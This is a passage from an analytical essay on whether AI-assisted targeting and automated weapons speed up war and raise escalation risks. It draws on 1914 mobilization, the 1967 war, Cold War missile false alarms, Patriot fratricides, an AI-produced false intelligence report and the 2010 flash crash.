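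According to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026), Palantir later changed Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before making a recommendation. This is a sensible use of the time saved, because if software cuts ten hours of preparation to one, staff can spend another hour on checks and still finish eight hours sooner. But reviewing the same outdated record again will give the same answer. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare the military's records with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person. That comparison would have been more likely to save the school.

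### Machines against planning staffs

The US Air Force has tested planning software against people in a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, in 2025, software recommended responses to battle problems in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it. Air University, the Air Force's education center, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, although the companies that built it had spent only two weeks on it. The third experiment required full courses of action, meaning plans for which forces should do what, by which route and with how much fuel.

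| DASH 3, as reported by the Air Force | Time | Viable plans |
|---|---|---|
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |
| Best software | Under 1 minute | 97% |

These figures, which Nellis Air Force Base published, are the best available evidence that machines can speed up military planning without making it worse. But the 97% is the result for the best of several tools, and the scenario combined military services in a way that Air Force training doesn't usually cover, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains. People who had practiced for it might have done better than 48%. The judges also assessed whether plans were viable, not whether they would beat an enemy who responds.

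Speed also creates work for whoever has to choose a plan. In the second experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A person who spent one minute on each would need five hours to read the solutions to a single problem, so in practice the software has to rank its own solutions. An officer involved in that experiment told Breaking Defense (2025) that some of the plans weren't viable, and that the errors were subtle, like choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. He expected the error rate to fall, and the later 97% suggests he was right. But a reviewer who sees 97 good plans in a row is less likely to spot the bad ones.

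### Ukraine and the jammed drone

In Ukraine, some of the most useful autonomy does very little to speed up decisions. Both armies jam the radio signals that connect drones to their operators, and a drone near its target is often low and close to the enemy's jammers. If the link fails in the last few hundred meters, the drone will probably miss. Onboard software can prevent this by steering the drone toward a vehicle that the operator selected on the screen while the link still worked.

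Suppose jamming limits ten ordinary drones to two hits, while ten with onboard guidance score six. The army gets three times as many hits from the same number of drones, but the operator takes just as long to authorize an attack after sighting a vehicle. The army can therefore require human approval before the final dive and lose almost none of this benefit. Onboard guidance also helps whichever side is being jammed, attacker or defender, so it gives neither an obvious reason to shoot first.

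Russia's V2U drone goes a step further and can reportedly choose its own targets without human approval after jamming cuts the link to its operator. It needs this ability because the operator can't be reached, which would be a problem even if the operator could decide instantly. Governments often use "autonomy" to mean either faster decisions or the ability to operate despite jamming, so a rival that hears about autonomous drones may assume it faces a faster enemy when it faces one that is harder to jam.

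Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times for an article in March 2026 said it always leaves the final decision to strike to an operator. One reason is accuracy. In Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. These figures are old, and CSIS says Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. Overconfidence is more worrying than low accuracy, because an operator with a few seconds to decide may have only the machine's confidence rating to go on.

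### Where the time goes

The gain from a faster step depends on how much of the total time that step used to take. If a step takes a share $s$ of the total and software makes it $k$ times faster, the whole job takes this fraction of the time it did before:

$$(1 - s) + \frac{s}{k}$$

For Cukor's analysts, $s$ was 0.97. If software gathers data ten times faster, their job takes 0.03 + 0.097, or about 13% of the original time, which makes them nearly eight times faster. If the planners in the third DASH experiment were sending aircraft that needed two hours to reach the target, cutting the planning from 19 minutes to one would shorten the whole operation from 139 minutes to 121, a saving of 13%. The same 18 minutes would be decisive in defending against a missile that arrives in ten minutes, because a plan that took 19 minutes would come too late.

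The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay made a broader version of this argument in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They treat AI as a tool that makes prediction easier, where prediction means using available data to fill in missing information. Decisions also require good data and judgment about which outcomes are worth having. Both become more valuable as prediction gets easier, so they conclude that armies that use AI will depend more on people. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay added that AI does well in business because stable institutions supply plenty of data and fairly clear goals, which war usually lacks.

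Minab supports the point about data, as does a false AI-assisted report about a Chinese ship's cargo, which nearly led American forces to board the ship. British targeting practice, described in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026), illustrates the point about judgment. A legal adviser considers whether British forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should, since a lawful strike might still anger a country whose help Britain will need to end the war. The answer to the second question isn't in records of past strikes, and a commander who faces that question every 86 seconds has little time to consider it.

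Politics was the main constraint in Iran. By July, according to reporting that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told Washington that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Choosing targets faster would have helped very little by then. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, said that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war hadn't proved them right. American forces could destroy the listed targets, but the Iranian government, now led by Khamenei's son, still had to decide to stop fighting.

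The bottleneck argument has weaknesses too. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote before language models could draft a plan, and the third DASH experiment suggests that software can now do some of the work staff officers would have called judgment. Logistics may also become less of a bottleneck. The Pentagon now uses Maven for supply chains, readiness and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). The argument hardly applies to a warship under missile attack, where the data come from the ship's own radar and everyone on board agrees on the goal.

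The measured gains from automation are in gathering data, matching weapons to targets and drafting plans, all tasks that begin after someone has decided what the force should achieve. This section cites no comparable trial of close defense against missiles, but the gain is hard to doubt when an engagement lasts 15 seconds. Nobody has shown a similar gain in deciding whether to attack, what to demand or when to stop.

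### Did speed favor the side that struck first?

The United States and Israel gained by going first. In the first 100 hours, American aircraft essentially neutralized Iran's air defenses and weakened its ability to launch missiles, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*. An anonymous source told the Washington Post, as relayed by the website Hvylya, that Maven and Claude had turned weeks of planning into "real-time operations" and so reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If true, this is the kind of gain that would tempt a government to attack first. But the attackers also had surprise, air superiority and years of preparation, and no published data show how much Maven added.

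Fast targeting would also help a country that is attacked first. In the example of Fearon's model, a state wins 60% of the time if it attacks first and 40% if it doesn't. If fast targeting adds 15 points to both chances, the advantage of attacking first is still 20 points. But if an enemy's first strike would knock out the networks that fast targeting needs, as Schneider fears for heavily networked forces, only the state's chance when it attacks first rises, and the advantage grows to 35 points. That is more than the combined cost of war in the example, so no deal would hold.

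Iran never had a comparable system, so the war can't show what happens when both sides have one. It does show how risky waiting can look to the slower side, since Iran lost its leader and most of its air defenses in four days. Yet Iran was still able to fight for almost nine months. Another government in its position might conclude that it should have struck first, or, in line with the survivability argument, that it should spread out its missiles and choose its leaders' successors early.

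Governments may also learn different lessons depending on how long a war they expect. After four days of bombing, Hegseth called the results "incredible. Historic, really." By November the campaign looked much less like a victory. A leader who expects a long war should give more weight to the later results, but one who hopes to seize an island before anyone can help it may think only the first four days matter.

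## Has fear of being struck first started wars?

Wars started for fear of being struck first are rare, according to the best-known attempt to count them. In a 1995 article, *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined nearly 70 wars between states since 1816. He called a war preemptive if the attacker started it mainly because it expected to be attacked soon. He found three: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

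If that is about right, it weakens the view that faster forces will push governments into striking first. A surprise attack must have looked advantageous to many more than three governments in two centuries, so something usually stops leaders from launching one. That restraint may or may not hold when machines make decisions faster. The argument also depends heavily on the First World War, by far the largest of the three cases and the one historians argue about most.

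### The price of a day in July 1914

On June 28, 1914, an assassin in Sarajevo killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Austria-Hungary prepared to punish Serbia, with Germany's support. Russia backed Serbia, and France was Russia's ally. Before any of these armies could fight at full strength, it had to mobilize by calling up reservists and sending them to the border by train, which multiplied its strength within two weeks. A country that started before its rivals would have more men at the border for a few days.

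Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, collected leaders' views on the danger of delaying mobilization in 1914. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, told the cabinet that France would lose 10 to 12 miles of territory for each day's delay. His German counterpart, Helmuth von Moltke, urged Austria-Hungary on July 30 to mobilize, arguing that every hour of delay made things worse. A Russian general warned that Russia could lose the war before it had time to "unsheath our sword". The Prussian war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, was less anxious and seemed to think Germany could start mobilizing two or three days after Russia and still finish first.

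Governments usually picked up signs of secret preparations within 6 to 18 hours and decided on a response within a day or two. Van Evera therefore estimates that the biggest possible head start was two to four days. At Joffre's rate, France would have lost 20 to 48 miles of territory in that time.

A head start is tempting only if a state can act in secret for a while, its early move changes the ratio of forces, and the new ratio lets it take or hold more ground. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, apparently believed Russia met the first condition and could mobilize without Germany knowing immediately. Officials at his ministry were astonished when the German ambassador walked in with one of the red posters calling up reservists.

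The third condition is where belief in the offensive mattered. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defense much stronger, but most European armies had convinced themselves that the new technology favored the attacker. Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, offered a mathematical proof that better guns help the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. With guns that fire ten times a minute, the gap grows to 10,000. But the attackers still fire only twice as many bullets as the defenders, and they now have to cross open ground under ten times as much fire. Anyone who argues that faster targeting favors the attacker because it hits more targets per day could be making the same mistake.

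Van Evera argues that leaders who understood the strength of defense would have known that a few days' lead couldn't decide the First World War, and could have let the other side go first. He calls the war only "in some modest measure preemptive", and also partly preventive, because German leaders expected Russia to be too strong for them within two or three years.

The most clearly preemptive step was a small one, Germany's surprise attack on Liège. Germany planned to invade France through Belgium and needed the railway tunnels and bridges there intact. Moltke thought German troops could capture them intact only by surprising the Belgians at the very start of the war. German mobilization therefore led straight into an attack, with no pause at the border for diplomacy.

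### Did the timetables overtake the diplomats?

According to the popular account of 1914, leaders tried to pull back at the last moment, but military schedules forced them into war. The historian Marc Trachtenberg tests this account in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) and accepts part of it.

Germany hoped to defeat France while Russia was still assembling its army, so each day of unanswered Russian preparation made the plan less workable. Russia decided on its first preparations on July 24 and 25 and tried to keep them secret, which Trachtenberg takes as a sign that its leaders knew how risky the preparations were. German intelligence noticed them anyway, and when the generals in Berlin demanded action a few days later, they were largely reacting to what they had learned about Russia.

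The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had assumed that Russia was bluffing. On July 29 he learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary, and at 3 a.m. the next day he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated settlement. By July 31 Britain's foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to put similar pressure on France and Russia by telling them that if they refused a reasonable German proposal, Britain would have nothing more to do with the consequences. But Russia had ordered general mobilization the evening before, and Germany was already responding.

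Trachtenberg therefore thinks it "largely correct" that Russia's general mobilization cut off talks that might have produced a deal. He warns against taking this too far, because the threat of war had also started the talks. Bethmann changed course only after Russia's partial mobilization convinced him the danger was real. Governments also made poor use of the days they had. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought anyone gave to terms that might satisfy Austria-Hungary and still leave Serbia a sovereign country.

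Keir Lieber, the critic of offense-defense theory, rejects the preemptive reading altogether in *The New History of World War I* (2007). He argues that German leaders provoked the war to dominate the continent, not out of fear that their enemies would move first, and that they knew it would probably be long and bloody. Some of the evidence Trachtenberg reviews points the same way. In 1905 Moltke predicted that a war against France alone would be long and exhausting even if Germany won, and some General Staff studies concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as planned.

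This weakens the claim that Germany's generals all expected a quick victory. It does less to weaken the claim that they thought days mattered, because a general can expect a long war and still believe that a bad start would lose it. Moltke, the pessimist, also told Vienna that every hour counted.

The political scientist Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, calls the sequence of mobilizations a distraction. In his view, Germany wanted to fight before Russia grew too strong, while Russia and France mobilized because they believed war was coming within days. By that account, the war was preventive for Germany and close to preemptive for its opponents. Fear of moving second probably affected when the armies moved and how little time diplomats had more than it affected Germany's willingness to fight. If so, the First World War barely belongs on Reiter's list.

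### Why leaders hold back

Reiter explains his low count by arguing that striking first hurts the attacker politically. It looks like the aggressor, so allies may refuse to help, neutral countries may side with the victim, and the public at home may be less willing to fight.

In 1914, General Joffre warned the French cabinet that each day's delay in mobilizing would lose miles of territory. The government still put off full mobilization until Germany had issued ultimatums to Russia and France, because it wanted Germany to be the one that started the war. It thought British support and a united public mattered more than mobilizing early.

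China's decision to enter the Korean War in 1950 is a weaker case of preemption than it first appears. American forces were advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border, and Chinese leaders feared they would not stop there. But China had warned the United States in early October, through India's ambassador, that it would intervene, and its main forces crossed the border more than two weeks later. Those forces hid their movements well, but fear of a particular American attack within hours or days had little to do with China's decision.

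Studies of the related claim that wars are more common when attack has the advantage don't clearly support it either. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon (1997) examined three and a half centuries of evidence and found it decidedly mixed.

In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) looks beyond preemption and argues that leaders want to keep the freedom to back out of wars they don't want, even when giving it up would make their threats more believable. In a chapter on brinkmanship, he finds that crises since 1945 have almost never escalated into wars by accident, and that leaders carefully controlled the risks in the Berlin, Taiwan Strait and Cuban missile crises. This is encouraging, but leaders had time to exercise that control. President John F. Kennedy had almost a week to discuss the missiles in Cuba before he announced a response.

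### June 1967

The clearest modern case is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. That May, Egypt moved troops into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Each country could destroy the other's air force on the ground, because Egypt kept most of its planes in the open and Israel had only a handful of airfields.

Very few attacks in history have shown as large a first-move advantage as Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force on June 5, 1967. Israel knew the Egyptian bases in detail, including when the dawn patrols landed. It attacked that morning after the patrols were down, sending almost its entire combat fleet and keeping only about a dozen planes for defense. In around three hours it destroyed roughly 300 Egyptian aircraft, most of the air force.

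Egypt's commanders had also seen the advantage of striking first. They had prepared an air strike on Israel for late May, but President Gamal Abdel Nasser called it off after American and Soviet warnings. On June 2 he told his generals to expect an Israeli attack within days. The head of the air force objected to waiting, but Nasser thought that striking first would bring in the United States, and he badly underestimated the damage Egypt would suffer by waiting. Both governments were tempted to strike first, and Egypt held back for the kind of reason Reiter gives.

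Even this war wasn't purely preemptive. American intelligence agencies didn't think Egypt was about to attack, and expected Israel to win quickly whoever moved first. Menachem Begin, who sat in the Israeli cabinet in 1967, said in 1982 that Egypt's deployment hadn't proved Nasser was about to attack, and that Israel had decided to attack him. Israel also wanted the straits open, and it couldn't keep its reservists away from their jobs for months.

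Israel made the opposite choice six years later. On the morning of October 6, 1973, its leaders knew that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. The chief of staff asked to bomb first, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused, largely because she feared losing American help. The case is about as good a test of Reiter's explanation as history offers, because the warning was much firmer than in 1967. But Israel now held the Sinai as a buffer, and its leaders thought their forces could survive the first blow, so the case also fits the view that survivability matters more than speed.

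### What the count leaves out

To judge how dangerous a first-move advantage is, one would need to know what share of crises with a strong one ended in war, not just that fear of being struck first started three of nearly 70 wars. Three wars would mean a 30% risk per crisis if there were ten such crises, but only 1% if there were 300. Nobody has a reliable list of these crises, because compiling one would require knowing what leaders privately believed in crises that ended without war.

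Leaders who see the danger also try to reduce it. They may compromise early, or spend heavily on submarines and hardened silos so that neither side gains from a surprise attack. When these efforts work, they prevent wars, so a low number of preemptive wars could mean either that the incentive to strike first is weak or that governments worked hard to contain it. In the second case, new weapons that make those precautions obsolete could make such wars more likely.

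The list may also omit wars in which a first-move advantage only left less room for a deal, as in Fearon's bargaining model, and historians attributed the war to another cause. Almost every attacker has a reason to claim that the enemy was about to strike, so a researcher who trusted leaders' public statements would make the opposite error and count far too many preemptive wars.

The nuclear record is too short to be of much use. Suppose there have been ten serious crises between nuclear powers, none of which led to a nuclear first strike. Even if each crisis had a 26% chance of leading to a first strike, there would still be about a 5% chance that none did. The record therefore rules out a very high risk, but the risk could still be higher than most people would tolerate.

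Counting wars also gives small and large wars equal weight. The First World War killed around ten million soldiers, so if fear of moving second was even a modest part of its cause, the rarity of such wars isn't very reassuring.

### From red posters to software settings

Van Evera's three conditions are useful for comparing 1914 with automated forces. Secrecy is easier now. Russia ordered general mobilization at 6 p.m. on July 30, and Berlin had reliable confirmation by 11:45 the next morning, when only about a twentieth of a two-week mobilization was over. If a drone swarm needs two minutes to destroy its target and the defender needs 30 seconds to recognize the attack, a quarter of the attack is over before the defender can begin to respond. A government can also turn off human approval without a public notice like the posters that announced mobilization in 1914.

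Whether an early strike changes the balance of forces depends on how exposed those forces are. Striking first was decisive in 1967 because planes were parked in the open, and it could be decisive again if drones were stored in one warehouse. It is less certain that the attacker can then use its advantage to get what it wants, as the United States found in Iran.

Software lets a government change course more easily than railways did. Russian generals told their government that a partial mobilization would disrupt the railways and make a full one impossible for some time, which left it a choice between full mobilization and retreat. A government can switch its weapons to automatic and back in seconds, as long as they haven't started firing.

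But that switch is a poor way to send a warning. Russia's partial mobilization persuaded Bethmann to negotiate because he could find out about it and knew how much it meant. A change in software won't make a rival more willing to compromise if the rival can't see it. A rival that only suspects the change may become more frightened without learning anything about what the other side wants.

The need for allies and public support should still restrain a government considering a surprise attack with autonomous weapons, as it did France in 1914. Fast software doesn't make the government look less like an aggressor. This is a good reason to doubt that automation will make deliberate preemption common. But political restraint wouldn't prevent a flash war, because no leader chooses one, and Reiter's definition wouldn't count such a war as preemptive.

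Stopping such a fight would require exchanging messages faster than anyone managed in 1914. Fifteen hours before Russia ordered general mobilization, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told Vienna to negotiate, but he was already too late.

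## What accidents show about fast automated systems

No flash war has happened yet, so evidence on whether fast systems escalate by mistake has to come from accidents elsewhere, mainly in missile warning, air defense and finance. American and Soviet officers recognized several warnings of missile attack as false within minutes. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot crews had a minute or less to decide whether to fire, and they killed three friendly airmen.

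### Test data and a 46-cent chip

On November 9, 1979, screens at four American command posts showed a full-scale Soviet missile attack. One post was the headquarters of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missiles and aircraft heading for North America. NORAD had been testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the false data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

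Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the response to the false alarm. Bomber crews went to their planes, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. But the radar sites reported to the warning center that they had detected no missiles. Wright adds that officers were skeptical from the start because relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm. That calm ended within months, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

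Five weeks earlier, on October 3, a smaller error had left less time to respond. A radar in Oregon mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a missile from a submarine. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski how chilling it was to hear NORAD repeat, with four or five minutes left, that it had high confidence in the system. The rules required the Pentagon's duty officer to bring Brzezinski and the defense secretary into the call, but the officer held off, partly because no second radar had confirmed the track.

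The next serious alarm came at 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980. Most of the timeline below comes from *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Jimmy Carter. The Strategic Air Command (SAC) ran the U.S. nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

| Minutes after the first false display | Screens | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | SAC sees two missiles from submarines, then 200 | SAC phones NORAD, which sees none |
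| Under 2 | | SAC tells bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC sees 2,020 long-range missiles | |
| 12 | The Pentagon sees 200 missiles, then 220 that have supposedly landed already | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference, then a more senior one |
| 32 | | The senior conference ends, and SAC stands down a minute later |

NORAD kept its lines to the other command posts open by constantly sending them messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip was replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens got their data by another route, so they showed nothing wrong, and its staff could not see the outgoing messages. Engineers added a program to catch the fault, but when the fault came back on June 6, the program missed it and SAC's crews started their engines again.

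Hart and Goldwater's report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), found that all the command posts had recognized the June 3 data as false within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The two senators concluded that the United States had in no way come close to nuclear war. But *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, concluded that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis.

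Brzezinski's experience suggests the senators were a little too reassuring. In a memoir quoted in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the former CIA director Robert Gates recounts that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from phoning Carter, who would have had three to seven minutes to decide, when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to June 3, 1980. The later date seems more likely, since the June alarm began in the middle of the night and a chip was filling its messages with 2s. If so, Brzezinski was preparing to recommend retaliation when the people watching the sensors already doubted the attack,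 and getting their doubts to him faster would have reduced the danger.

NORAD's staff were experienced at rejecting alarms. In 1979 they held 78 conferences about signals of a possible threat to North America, about one every five days. Very few reached the next level, which brought in senior officers, and none reached the level that included the president. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

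People could stop these alarms because they had a second source of information. A machine that launched weapons based on NORAD's messages alone would have started a nuclear war in June 1980, but if it had first compared those messages with the radars and satellites, it would have rejected them sooner than the officers did. SAC later told its duty officer to make this comparison under most conditions before alerting the bombers.

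### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov had much less information. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared that the West would attack under cover of a NATO exercise that autumn, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

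Petrov was the duty officer at a satellite warning center south of Moscow on September 26, 1983. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. He had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. The missiles would still have been too far away for Soviet radars to see, so he couldn't get the confirmation that NORAD had. He reported the warning as a false alarm. In later interviews he said that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he hadn't trusted the new satellite system, but also that he hadn't been sure. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

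Petrov's decision is the strongest argument for having a person in the warning chain, because he used knowledge about wars and governments that the computer didn't have. But his reasoning could have failed, since an enemy trying to kill the Soviet leadership might have started with just a few missiles. If a warning program had a rule to ignore small attacks, an enemy could exploit the rule by starting with a small attack.

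Petrov's decision probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. He couldn't launch anything himself, and his superiors would still have had to act on his report if he had confirmed the attack. Podvig's history suggests that the Soviet command system was built largely to wait for nuclear explosions. But a wrong report would have reached frightened leaders with only minutes to decide.

### Firing before the missiles land

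False alarms like these can cause a nuclear war only if a government is willing to launch on warning. The Pentagon calls its version "launch under attack". Bruce Blair argued that safeguards weakened once this option entered American war plans in the late 1970s, because the earlier practice had been to confirm an attack before launching.

The June 3 conference lasted longer than a Soviet missile would have taken to arrive, too long for a president who planned to launch on warning. Even the eight minutes NORAD took in November 1979 would have been more than half the flight time of a missile launched from a submarine near the coast.

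Supporters of launching on warning argue that a Russian surprise attack could otherwise destroy America's land-based missiles in their silos. Wright replied in 2015 that if the United States lost all 450 of them, it would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines, and that any enemy deterred by 1,500 warheads would also be deterred by 1,050. Officials had told him that presidents should keep every option, and that taking missiles off alert could set off a race to put them back on alert in a crisis. To prevent such a race, Wright proposed removing the option to launch on warning from the war plans, so that there would be no reason to put the missiles back on alert. His case is much weaker for a country with few launchers and no submarines.

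SAC reacted to the June 3 alarm in under two minutes by having bomber crews start their engines. This protected the bombers while officers checked the warning, and it did no harm because the crews could turn the engines off again, whereas a launched missile cannot be recalled.

Even a reversible step can frighten the other side. After the 1980 alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon what would happen if Soviet officers saw American forces going on alert and responded with their own alert. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

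### A minute to decide

The Patriot is an American air defense system that can shoot down aircraft and missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The device on the Tornado that should have identified it as friendly wasn't working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired, killing both airmen on the Tornado.

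The British inquiry found that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if this crew had waited, the Tornado's path would probably have changed enough for the software to reclassify it. A slower system could therefore have saved the aircraft even if nobody had used the extra time to think. The battery also lacked the communications equipment that would have shown its crew the wider airspace.

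A day or so later, instruments on an American F-16 warned that a radar had locked on to it. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The incident resembled Schelling's example of the householder and the burglar, except that both parties were on the same side.

On April 2, Patriot software misidentified a US Navy Hornet as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the crew had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. Their headquarters told them to bring the launchers to ready, which wasn't an order to fire. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew had only seconds to override it and didn't realize they needed to.

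The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots had engaged, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If software mistook just one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, that many flights would produce about four false targets. A crew that fired at everything the software called a missile would then be wrong almost a third of the time, even though the software would identify 99.99% of friendly flights correctly.

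Crews can make this kind of mistake with newer equipment too. In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two US Navy jets for Houthi missiles. They fired at both within about a minute, hitting one and narrowly missing the other, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer on watch for the carrier group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. A person who can in theory stop a weapon may take longer to understand the problem than the weapon takes to fire.

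### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces received a false intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. The military came close to acting on it, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which CNN published in September. The article relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon didn't respond to CNN's questions.

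*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an incident that began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which went out across the military. Aircraft took off, and two of CNN's sources said armed troops were preparing to board. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying.

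One source told CNN that the episode "almost started a war", though China might well have answered a boarding with only a furious protest. The error was still serious, and CNN's sources said that comparable ones had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Machine reaction speed had very little to do with this. Cargo ships are slow, and although nobody has published a timeline, the military probably had hours to check the report. People made every decision to act, but trusted a document that looked like any other intelligence report, much as the officers who approved the Minab strike relied on an old record. AI helped create the error and then put it in an official format, which hid the best reason to doubt it. Another approval step would have helped only if the approver had known to ask where the claim came from.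 In 1980, by contrast, SAC's officers could see the sensor readings next to the false numbers. CNN found that the American military had no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

### How trading programs fed on each other

The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010 is the best-documented case of fast machines reacting to one another. It centered on the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. American regulators published their findings that fall.

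At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, and the sale finished in about 20 minutes. WatersTechnology's *SEC-CFTC Find Flash-Crash Smoking Gun* reports that the program took no account of price or time. Its selling rate was based only on volume, with a target of 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

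For the first nine minutes, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed much of the selling. But these firms don't like to hold much for long, and over the next three minutes they sold aggressively too. Their trades raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 3,600 in the next. If other traders pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 80,000, the program sells 7,200, even though nobody new wants to buy.

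The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the inquiry found that investors who wanted to get out sold about 80,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, but those who wanted to get in bought only about 50,000. The other 30,000 went to traders who didn't want to keep them. Just before the fall ended, high-frequency traders passed 27,000 contracts among themselves in 14 seconds.

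At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but they couldn't complete a trade. The CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The price steadied and then rose. The pause ended the fall even though the fund's program, which had helped start it, kept selling until 2:51.

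During the 2010 flash crash, a five-second halt in futures trading was far too short for anyone to investigate, but it calmed the market by stopping everyone at once, which interrupted the feedback between programs. Trading in individual shares got worse because many firms' systems stopped separately when prices moved too far, while others kept trading. With so many buyers gone, some shares sold for a penny.

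No program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the trading records, concludes that high-frequency traders didn't cause it and traded much as they had on the three previous days. This is worrying for armed forces, because each system might work as intended when tested alone. It may also have been luck that the five-second pause worked. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might not be enough after a big news event.

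### Who can pause a war?

Scharre points out that nobody can halt two countries' weapons the way an exchange can halt trading. Each country could program its own forces to pause, but if only one side paused, it might suffer heavy losses. If an enemy destroys 10% of a swarm's remaining drones every two seconds, a swarm that holds its fire for ten seconds loses about 41% of them. If the alarm is false, the swarm loses no drones by pausing.

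A state can risk a pause if enough of its force will survive it. This is the argument for survivable forces, applied to seconds instead of minutes. A state can also choose which actions to pause. A ship's guns might shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while firing at the ship or base that launched them would require a person's approval. The crew would keep most of their protection, and an accidental exchange would be less likely to spread. Strategic Air Command did something similar in June 1980, when it quickly started its bombers' engines but left the decision to attack to senior leaders.

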